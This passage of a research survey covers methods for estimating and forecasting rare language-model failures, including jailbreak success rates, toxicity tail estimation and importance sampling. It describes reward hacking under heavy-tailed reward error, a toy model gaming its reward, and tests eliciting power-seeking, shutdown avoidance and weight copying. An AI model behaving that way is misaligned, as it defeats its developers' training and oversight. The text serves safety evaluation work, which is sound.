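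Testing also yields the least data where the tail matters most. If a tester tries a prompt 10,000 times without success, its chance of success per attempt could be one in 50,000, one in a billion or lower. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution whose share of very small probabilities matches the share of prompts with no successes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the averages on a logarithmic scale. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise fits a Beta distribution to a few attempts per harmful query. Both methods have to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution.

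The variation is better established than the exact power law. Angell and colleagues also found it, and their estimates for paraphrases of a single request differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Are the worst answers extremely bad?

None of this concerns severity, since a prompt that takes a million attempts to break may yield a fairly mild answer. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied severity directly by measuring toxicity. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion from 0 to 1.

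Zhou wanted to find out whether the tail index distinguishes between models with the same mean and conditional value-at-risk. Zhou fixed most of the rules before the full runs. The rules required, among other things, at least 500 values above the threshold, a good fit to the generalised Pareto formula and an estimate that stays stable when the threshold moves.

A score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a truly heavy tail. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimated tail indices were 0.91, 0.93, 0.98 and 1.21, which would indicate very heavy tails, but the formula fitted badly for three of the four models. Most completions scored close to zero and a few scores extended up to 1, which can look like a heavy tail over a limited range. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because so many scores were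 just below 1.

Zhou then replaced each score *s* with its logit, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit. With this change and a threshold at the 99th percentile, the indices were between −0.18 and roughly zero, and the formula fitted all four models. He concluded that the heavy tails were an artefact of the bounded score.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the new estimates are not very reliable. A threshold at the 99th percentile of 30,000 completions leaves only about 300 values above it, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500. He acknowledges that he chose that threshold after seeing the data. The estimates also varied considerably as the threshold changed.

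A deeper difficulty is that the tail index depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logit has an exponential tail with scale *σ*, and so an index of zero. The odds *s*/(1 − *s*) are the exponential of the logit, so the chance that they exceed *x* falls like x^(−1/σ), which is a heavy tail with index *σ*. The same completions are therefore light-tailed on the logit scale and heavy-tailed on the odds scale. To know whether harm is heavy-tailed, we have to know which scale tracks harm, and we can't determine that from the toxicity scores. Zhou claims only that the logit makes the formula fit, not that it is the best choice.

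### How much data a tail index needs

A small sample can suggest a difference in tails that mostly disappears with more data. In a pilot, Zhou ran one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 prompts, both normally and with random noise added to its input. The estimated index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed the test of fit, so passing that test did not show that the sample was large enough.

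The standard error of an estimated index is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of values above the threshold. The pilot had 100 such values in each condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. The apparent effect was barely larger than one standard error.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *Δ* between two models, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs at least

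n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

values above the threshold for each model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *ξ* near zero and *Δ* = 0.10, the answer is about 1,570. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, only one completion in twenty exceeds it, so the tester needs 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. At the 99th percentile, even a difference of 0.10 requires about 157,000 prompts, and Zhou's 300 values could reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.23.

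These are minimum figures. Zhou also required that the two confidence intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.10. In simulations with about 1,500 values per model, this stricter rule had an 80% chance of being met only when the true difference was around 0.15.

Trying several thresholds can also produce a misleading positive result if only one is reported. At the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, but the difference disappeared at neighbouring thresholds.

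Only one of the six pairs of models was similar enough in mean and conditional value-at-risk for a fair comparison. The two models' tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest difference worth reporting, and the intervals overlapped. So he found no evidence that the tail index adds anything, but he could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

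He also tried a second score, based on how improbable another language model found each completion. The generalised Pareto formula did not fit this score for any model. Many of the highest values came from stray code, boilerplate and leftover formatting, which have little to do with harm. The study covers one benchmark and four small models, so it is much better evidence that tail estimates are fragile than that severe failures are light-tailed in general.

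### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Tail shape could also matter during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each answer under the new model with its probability under the original, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers.

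The reward model makes mistakes, so Kwa and colleagues write its reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are no better than before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

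The proof works by making a few extreme answers slightly more common. Choose a very high reward *t* and raise the probability of exceeding it to *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average reward, at a cost in divergence of roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Suppose the original model's chance of exceeding *t* is *t*⁻², a heavy tail, and let *c* = 10. With *t* = 1,000, one answer in 100 becomes extreme and the divergence is about 0.08. With *t* = 1,000,000, only one answer in 100,000 becomes extreme and the divergence is about 0.00015, but the average reward still rises by at least about 10. If the chance of exceeding *t* were e^(−t), an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so the penalty would work as intended.

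A model trained into this state would be very hard to detect by ordinary testing, because all but one in 100,000 of its answers could look normal. But the proof shows only that such models exist. Whether training produces one depends on the details, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large.

They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one estimate of the tail index around 0.20. Since nobody would deploy a model that writes random tokens, they give more weight to the Llama result and conclude that the rewards are probably light-tailed.

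Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They measured the reward and inferred the tail of the error from it, because nobody can observe the error directly.

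To see the effect in practice, they had to create it by training a small model with an added reward that grew very steeply with the number of times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" rather too often. Later, its answers were mostly that word, and the measured reward passed a billion.

More recent findings are similar. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) states that commonly used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, and its experiments also add heavy tails artificially. The tails could be different on unfamiliar prompts. Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption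 fails in practice, which would explain why earlier researchers saw quality decline under heavy optimisation.

### From scores to losses

The evidence therefore suggests that the number of attempts needed to produce a failure is heavy-tailed, at least for several models on the HarmBench prompts. It does not support the same claim about severity, because the toxicity estimates are too fragile to establish either a heavy or a light tail, and the reward measurements concern a training signal rather than severity.

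None of these studies measured how much harm a failure caused, and a toxicity score is a poor substitute. Zhou quotes three completions that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998. One is a fictional threat of violence, one is a football fan's complaint about his club, and one reports an argument between passengers. Their real-world consequences would be very different from those of working instructions for a weapon, which might contain no toxic language.

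Researchers in other fields do have data on losses. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* applies extreme value theory to the severity of losses in registered complaints. A similar study of language models would need recorded losses from a large number of incidents. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between the tail indices of two models would take more than 30,000 such incidents per model, even if both indices were close to zero.

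## Can a rare failure rate be measured without enormous samples?

Losses can be recorded only after a model is in use, but a tester can at least estimate how often it fails before release. Direct sampling takes about 100 million tests to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%. Rare-event methods, long used in physics and financial engineering, can need far fewer tests. The tester samples from an altered process in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

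The tester also has to decide what is random. Some methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's answers to it fail. Others vary the prompt and usually treat the answer as fixed.

### The problem for language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models that always choose the most probable next token. They asked how often such a model would choose a particular, very unlikely token on prompts drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution.

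One study compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to tokens on ordinary prompts, and extends that distribution to the point where the rare token would score highest, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than direct sampling.

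Extrapolation can go wrong if its assumptions about the model's activations are false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, describes this problem in a method called QLD. QLD records the activations from which the model computes its final token scores. It splits each record into a part that bears on the target token and a remainder, then combines every target-related part with every remainder, so 10,000 prompts give 100 million combinations. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. QLD makes them uncorrelated, which doesn't guarantee independence unless the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so its estimates can be biased.

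These methods need the model's weights, and they predict a single token. Most failures that people worry about involve a whole answer.

### How importance sampling works

Suppose the prompt *c* is fixed and the tester wants *Q(c)*, the probability that an answer fails. In importance sampling, the tester draws *k* answers from a second distribution *q*, called the proposal, and weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the proposal:

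Q̂(c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ, c) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c).

As before, *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

For example, suppose a model can fail in two ways. Failure A has a probability of 9 in 100,000 and failure B has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the total is 1 in 10,000. A proposal produces A 45% of the time and B 5% of the time. Both are now 5,000 times as common, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers the tester should see about 250 failures, and the estimate is

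250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

The typical error is about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be as precise, and a direct sample of 500 answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

This proposal is close to ideal because it makes both failures more common by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows why this matters. If *r* is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true rate is

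(1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The χ² term measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the original mix. It is zero in the example.

Now suppose A has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and B is the more common failure, at 9 in 100,000. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million answers. A tester who draws 500 answers will see about 250 examples of A, each with a weight of 1/50,000, and almost certainly none of B. The estimated failure rate will be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate.

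Nothing in the sample would alert the tester. The observed weights are all equal, which suggests an error of about 4.5%, but the formula gives a typical error of about 40 times the true rate. About one run in 2,000 will include a B, whose weight of 90 raises the estimate to around 0.18. Nearly every run gives an estimate that is far too low, although the average over all possible runs is correct.

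Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. A larger sample helps only if it is large enough to include the missing failures, which the proposal rarely produces.

### Estimating harmful answers with an altered model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Their direct tests on 313 requests had taken over three million answers per model, and they wanted a method that needed fewer.

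Their proposal is the same model with its internal activations shifted to make harmful answers more likely. A larger shift produces more failures but also takes the model further from its original behaviour. To limit this difference, they can blend the token probabilities of the altered and original models, and they can switch back to the original model after the opening of the answer. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give every token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used the same proposal for all of them.

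With 1,000 answers from the proposal, most estimates were close to the reference figures from 10,000 direct answers. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, so 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

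The comparison provides little evidence about rates below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 direct answers. A request with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if a failure happened to occur in the direct run, and the reference figure would then be at least ten times the true rate.

Some of their estimates are far lower. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². If that is right, 10,000 direct answers have about a one-in-20-million chance of containing a failure, and a tester would need about two trillion answers to see ten failures. But the estimate could be too low if the altered model mostly fails in ways that the original model almost never would, and misses the original's more likely failures.

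Even so, a very low estimate gives a lower limit on the true rate. Because importance sampling estimates are correct on average and never negative, they exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is above 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, provided the judge is right. Verification needs an upper limit, but the estimate doesn't give a comparable one. If the 10,000 direct answers contain no failures, they limit the rate only to about 3 in 10,000, roughly a billion times the lower limit.

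Judge errors can also have a much larger effect than in direct sampling. In the example with two failures, the proposal gives a harmless answer half the time, and each of these answers has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a sample of 500 answers, the estimate rises by 0.004, which is 40 times the true rate.

### Other wordings and unseen prompts

An estimate that takes less computation makes it practical to study many prompts, such as the 25 paraphrases of each request described earlier. For the request where Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², the worst paraphrase had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues checked the paraphrases with the highest estimates by direct sampling, and harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts.

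They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, the chance that at least one of *n* has a failure probability above *τ* is

1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one in 1,000 tested prompts has a failure probability above 0.1, another 1,000 prompts have about a 63% chance of including at least one that also exceeds 0.1.

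The researchers randomly chose 30% of 7,725 paraphrases for evaluation and used the other 70% to represent later use. Predictions from the smaller group matched results in the larger group well. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so if the researchers split the set by paraphrase, almost every request would have versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for unfamiliar ones. Extrapolating to prompts rarer than any in the test set requires further assumptions.

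### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate another way. In their main test, the event is a particular token appearing anywhere in an answer. The model gives a probability for that token at each step. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, and averaging the totals over many ordinary answers, gives the probability of the event. If the model gives the token a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, the total is one in a billion, even though the token never appeared. For the rarest events, these reference figures had a relative error of about 1%.

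They build the proposal by training a copy of the model to make the event more likely. Training needs a signal that shows progress before any failure has occurred, so they use the average log-probability of the target token. They also add a penalty that discourages the copy from moving too far from the original model, and adjust it according to how uneven the weights have become.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They measured how many samples were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2, their method needed about 1,100 samples after training, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. When they included the computation used for training, their method was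 about 950 times more efficient.

The gains were smaller when an event could happen in more complicated ways. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold in samples and 11-fold in total computing. For events more common than about 1 in 10,000, training the copy took more computing than it saved.

This is the best evidence that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities, but the events are much simpler than harmful answers, and the training signal was almost the same as the event. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, the tester would have to find a substitute, such as the probability of a delete command. Yang and colleagues explain that a substitute that also covers harmless answers only wastes samples, while one that misses some kinds of failure can cause severe under-coverage. The penalty on moving too far cannot recover those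 missed failures.

Long answers are another difficulty, because the weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token and small differences compound. If the original model gives every token a probability 1% higher than the proposal does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. The token tests used answers of at most 50 tokens, but an agent may write many thousands before it finishes a task.

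### The cross-entropy method

In some tasks, failures are concentrated in a small group of prompts, and a tester can learn to sample from that group without access to the weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

The study used nine templates with variable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The model answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. Voting removes many random slips and leaves the problems the model consistently gets wrong.

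The failures were often concentrated on a few inputs. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low contained the fraction 2/7. On another, a single value accounted for 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The cross-entropy method uses this concentration. At first, every value of each variable is equally likely. The tester samples problems, finds the failures and makes the values that occur in them more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the tester uses the resulting distribution as the proposal for importance sampling. If a value occurs in one problem in 20 under the original distribution but in half the problems under the proposal, a failure with that value counts as a tenth of a failure.

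Kim and colleagues also protect against under-coverage by drawing a fixed share of problems from the original distribution. If that share is a tenth, no problem can have a weight above 10, so a missed failure cannot have a weight as large as B's in the earlier example. The guarantee is much weaker when a method blends probabilities token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, because the limit then applies to each token, and the limit for the whole answer is the product of the limits for its tokens.

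Most of the savings were more than twofold, and the largest was 156-fold. The relative standard error was typically around 1%. On one template, with votes over 16 answers, the three models had these failure rates:

| Model | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b-low | 0.0254% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.0614% |

All three models are more than 99.9% accurate on this template, so an ordinary benchmark would barely distinguish them, even though the least reliable fails about 2.4 times as often as the most reliable.

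The researchers checked their confidence intervals against a billion simulated direct tests. For these, they drew repeatedly from 16 to 40 stored answers per problem, because generating new answers would have cost too much. The check therefore shows that the method recovers the failure rate in the stored answers, which may differ slightly from the rate in new ones.

The method learns from the failures it finds, so if the early rounds contain none, the sampling distribution does not change. Kim and colleagues left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures. The rates they estimated precisely were mostly between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is still above the 1 in 100,000 that five nines allows. The savings also depend on how concentrated the failures are. For Gemini on a template with a failure rate of 2.59%, the method was barely better than direct sampling. On the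 template with the 156-fold saving, the advantage nearly vanished when the vote used only four answers.

### Rewriting answers one step at a time

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics. The method needs a score for each answer, such as how hard the text is to read, and gradually moves towards answers with extreme scores.

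The procedure starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new answer has a more extreme score, the procedure keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the new answer with some probability and goes back to the old one if not. For answers of fixed length, the probability of keeping it is

min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))),

where *φ* is the score and *λ* controls the strength and direction of the preference. With *λ* = −1, for example, the procedure favours higher scores, and a new answer that scores two points lower has a 14% chance of replacing the old one. The sequence of answers is a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the current answer.

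The procedure runs chains with different values of *λ*, so that some stay near typical answers and others reach extreme ones. Because the chains cover overlapping ranges of scores, a statistical calculation can combine them to estimate how common each score is in the original model.

The researchers used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They gave it one opening sentence and studied 100-token continuations. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million continuations directly, using roughly the same total number of tokens as the chains. The chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure, and their estimates for rare scores had much narrower confidence intervals.

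Many of the rare answers that scored as hardest to read repeated one syllable dozens of times. No human would write them, and they lay far outside the training data, yet the model gave them fairly high probabilities.

A Markov chain can take a long time to reach every kind of answer. Dorman and colleagues discarded parts of the chains that had not settled. When they doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly their own value, so they think these estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

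Yang and colleagues tested the same approach on their token events, for which reliable reference figures were available. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, even with more computing than their own method used. They attribute the failure to the chain's small changes, which rarely move it from one isolated kind of answer to another.

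Dorman and colleagues say that their approach needs only the model's completions, so researchers could use it through a standard interface. The new ending comes from the model, so its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation. But the interface must continue a partly written answer, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. The approach also works best with a score that changes gradually. A judge that only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless" cannot guide the chain toward harmful answers until the chain has already found one.

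### RareTrap and black-box models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that uses only prompts and answers to estimate how often rare failures occur. It has been tried on over-generation, usually defined as an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and on extreme repetition, both of which waste computing.

The first step is to define a prompt distribution. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a surrogate, a separate and openly available model, represents tokens. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. It uses the surrogate only to generate prompts. Anyone with the same surrogate and formula can reproduce the distribution, but its prompts are strings of tokens that few people would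 ever type.

RareTrap then uses subset simulation, a method that engineers developed for estimating small failure probabilities. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones, each contained in the last. For over-generation, it works as follows:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and find the length that only the longest tenth of the answers reach. This is the first threshold.
2. Start from the 100 prompts that reached it and make small random changes to their underlying numbers. Keep a change only if the new answer also reaches the threshold. Another 900 queries bring the set back up to 1,000.
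3. Find the length that the longest tenth of this new set reaches, and repeat.
4. Once at least a tenth of the set reaches the target length, stop and record the exact share.

If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are the successive events, the probability of the last is

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort and a target of 6,000 tokens, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 23.3% of the answers reached the target. The estimate is therefore

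0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about 2.3 in 10,000. It took 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 queries. The same number of direct queries would produce an average of 0.86 failures, with a 42% chance of none. If the samples in each set were independent, RareTrap's relative error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need roughly 140,000 queries to match it. The real saving is smaller because prompts derived from the same starting point tend to produce similar answers.

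### What RareTrap found

Eshra and colleagues tested 10 open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the failure was common enough to measure with 200 direct queries. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated rate of over-generation ranged from about 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded 20,000 tokens on every prompt in its sample.

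The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, after 1,900 queries, and about 3.4 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, after 3,700 queries. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the random prompts with a safety filter, so the Claude estimate describes the model and its filter together.

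These rates depend heavily on the prompts. The researchers report that changing the surrogate changed the estimates for the same model and failure by up to two orders of magnitude. For instance, the over-generation rate for NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same switch raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%.

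Changing only the formula also made a large difference. In a test with 100 sets of random numbers, the median answer from Qwen3.5-9B reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens under RareTrap's formula but was 2,369 tokens long under a simpler one. The researchers therefore say that their figures are not estimates of how common these failures are in real use. Testers can still compare models on the same prompts if they use the same surrogate and formula.

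Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared the results with direct sampling. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the direct method's 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover, and say that much lower estimates remain unvalidated. They also acknowledge that ties, such as answers of identical length, can bias the results.

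RareTrap would be harder to use for harmful answers than for long ones, because length gives the method many intermediate steps on the way to failure. If a judge gives a harm score of zero to 999 answers out of 1,000, nearly all of the highest-scoring tenth are tied at zero, and the method has no useful first threshold. A failure that depends on one hidden phrase causes the same problem, because prompts close to the phrase may look no worse than any others.

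### Comparing the methods

The five methods in the table estimate failure rates for whole answers. Only Yang and colleagues have reference figures near one in a billion, and those come from adding up token probabilities instead of counting failures.

| Method | Access needed | What is random | Lowest rate checked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Answer | About 1 in 10,000, by direct sampling | Can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces |
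| Importance sampling with a trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Answer | About 1 in a billion, by calculation, for simple token events | Needs a training signal that covers every important kind of failure |
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts and answers, plus templates with known solutions | Prompt, and the answers that enter the vote | About 1 in 10,000, by resampling stored answers | Needs some early failures, concentrated in a few kinds of prompt |
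| Markov chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Answers, and the ability to continue a partial answer | Answer | About 1 in 100,000, in Yang and colleagues' comparison | Can get stuck among similar answers |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | Prompt; also the answer for GPT-5.4 and Claude | Four settings checked by direct sampling; much lower rates unvalidated | Needs a graded score, and the result depends on an artificial prompt distribution |

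## Can small tests forecast failures at deployment scale?

Even an efficient sampling method gives a failure rate only for the prompts a tester has chosen. After release, users will send far more prompts, including many that no tester thought of. Researchers have tried to forecast failures on these prompts in two ways: by measuring how close a model comes to failing on a small set of prompts and extrapolating to a much larger one, and by imitating deployment with real conversations that people had with the model's predecessor.

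### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour) among *n* prompts. They call this the worst-query risk. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
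2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about ten in 1,000 reach the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, which is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and turn that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

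The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The inner logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities such as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², which look almost the same on an ordinary scale. The outer logarithm lets the score take any value, so a forecast from the line can never be a probability above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The highest values from many kinds of distribution tend towards one of three families, and in the Gumbel family the logarithm of the tail share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues therefore call this the Gumbel-tail method. It assumes that the scores have a tail index of zero, but small samples give unreliable estimates of tail shape. The researchers expect the Gumbel family by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink with more training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

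The following numbers are invented. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and the fitted line gives these values:

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.14 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | −2.47 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 1 billion | −1.57 | about 1 in 125 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.22 to the score. The forecast is that a billion prompts will include one that fails about once in 125 attempts, although none of the 1,000 test prompts fails more often than about once in 100 million attempts.

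Small errors in the slope greatly change the forecast at that distance. Even if the tail is straight, ten scores determine the slope only to within about a third. If each tenfold increase really added a third less than 0.22, the worst of a billion prompts would fail about once in 1,900 attempts. If it added a third more, that prompt would fail about once in 22 attempts.

### What the researchers counted as harm

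Nobody can measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million by reading answers, so Jones and colleagues used substitutes that they could mostly calculate from token probabilities. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, meant to draw out the answer without mentioning it. They then used three proxies for harm:

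- the probability that the model gives one particular sentence containing harmful information;
- the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it;
- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere.

Checking for a single sentence takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. The key-word probability takes just as little compute and is usually higher, but an attacker could exploit it only by writing the opening of the model's answer. Counting key words in sampled answers comes closest to real use but takes far more compute. Even then, an answer can contain the key word without being very useful.

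### How accurate were the forecasts?

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also varied the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts and the simulated deployment from 10,000 to 90,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

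The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The Gumbel-tail method still did better than the baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores (and so a log-normal one to the negative log-probabilities). Typical prompts therefore determine the baseline's forecast for extreme ones, and its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. The baseline underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

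A failure can be likely across many prompts even when each prompt has only a tiny probability of causing it. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt. Their aggregate forecasts from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

For the more realistic proxy, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. In the cases that matter most, where a deployment prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test prompt did, the forecast gave the correct warning 75% of the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these questions, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They caution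 that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

All these experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same pool, so they varied the number of prompts but not the kind. Each pool held only about 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, since that is only a little further along the line on a logarithmic scale, but they have not tested this.

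### Why the line can miss

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real users' prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

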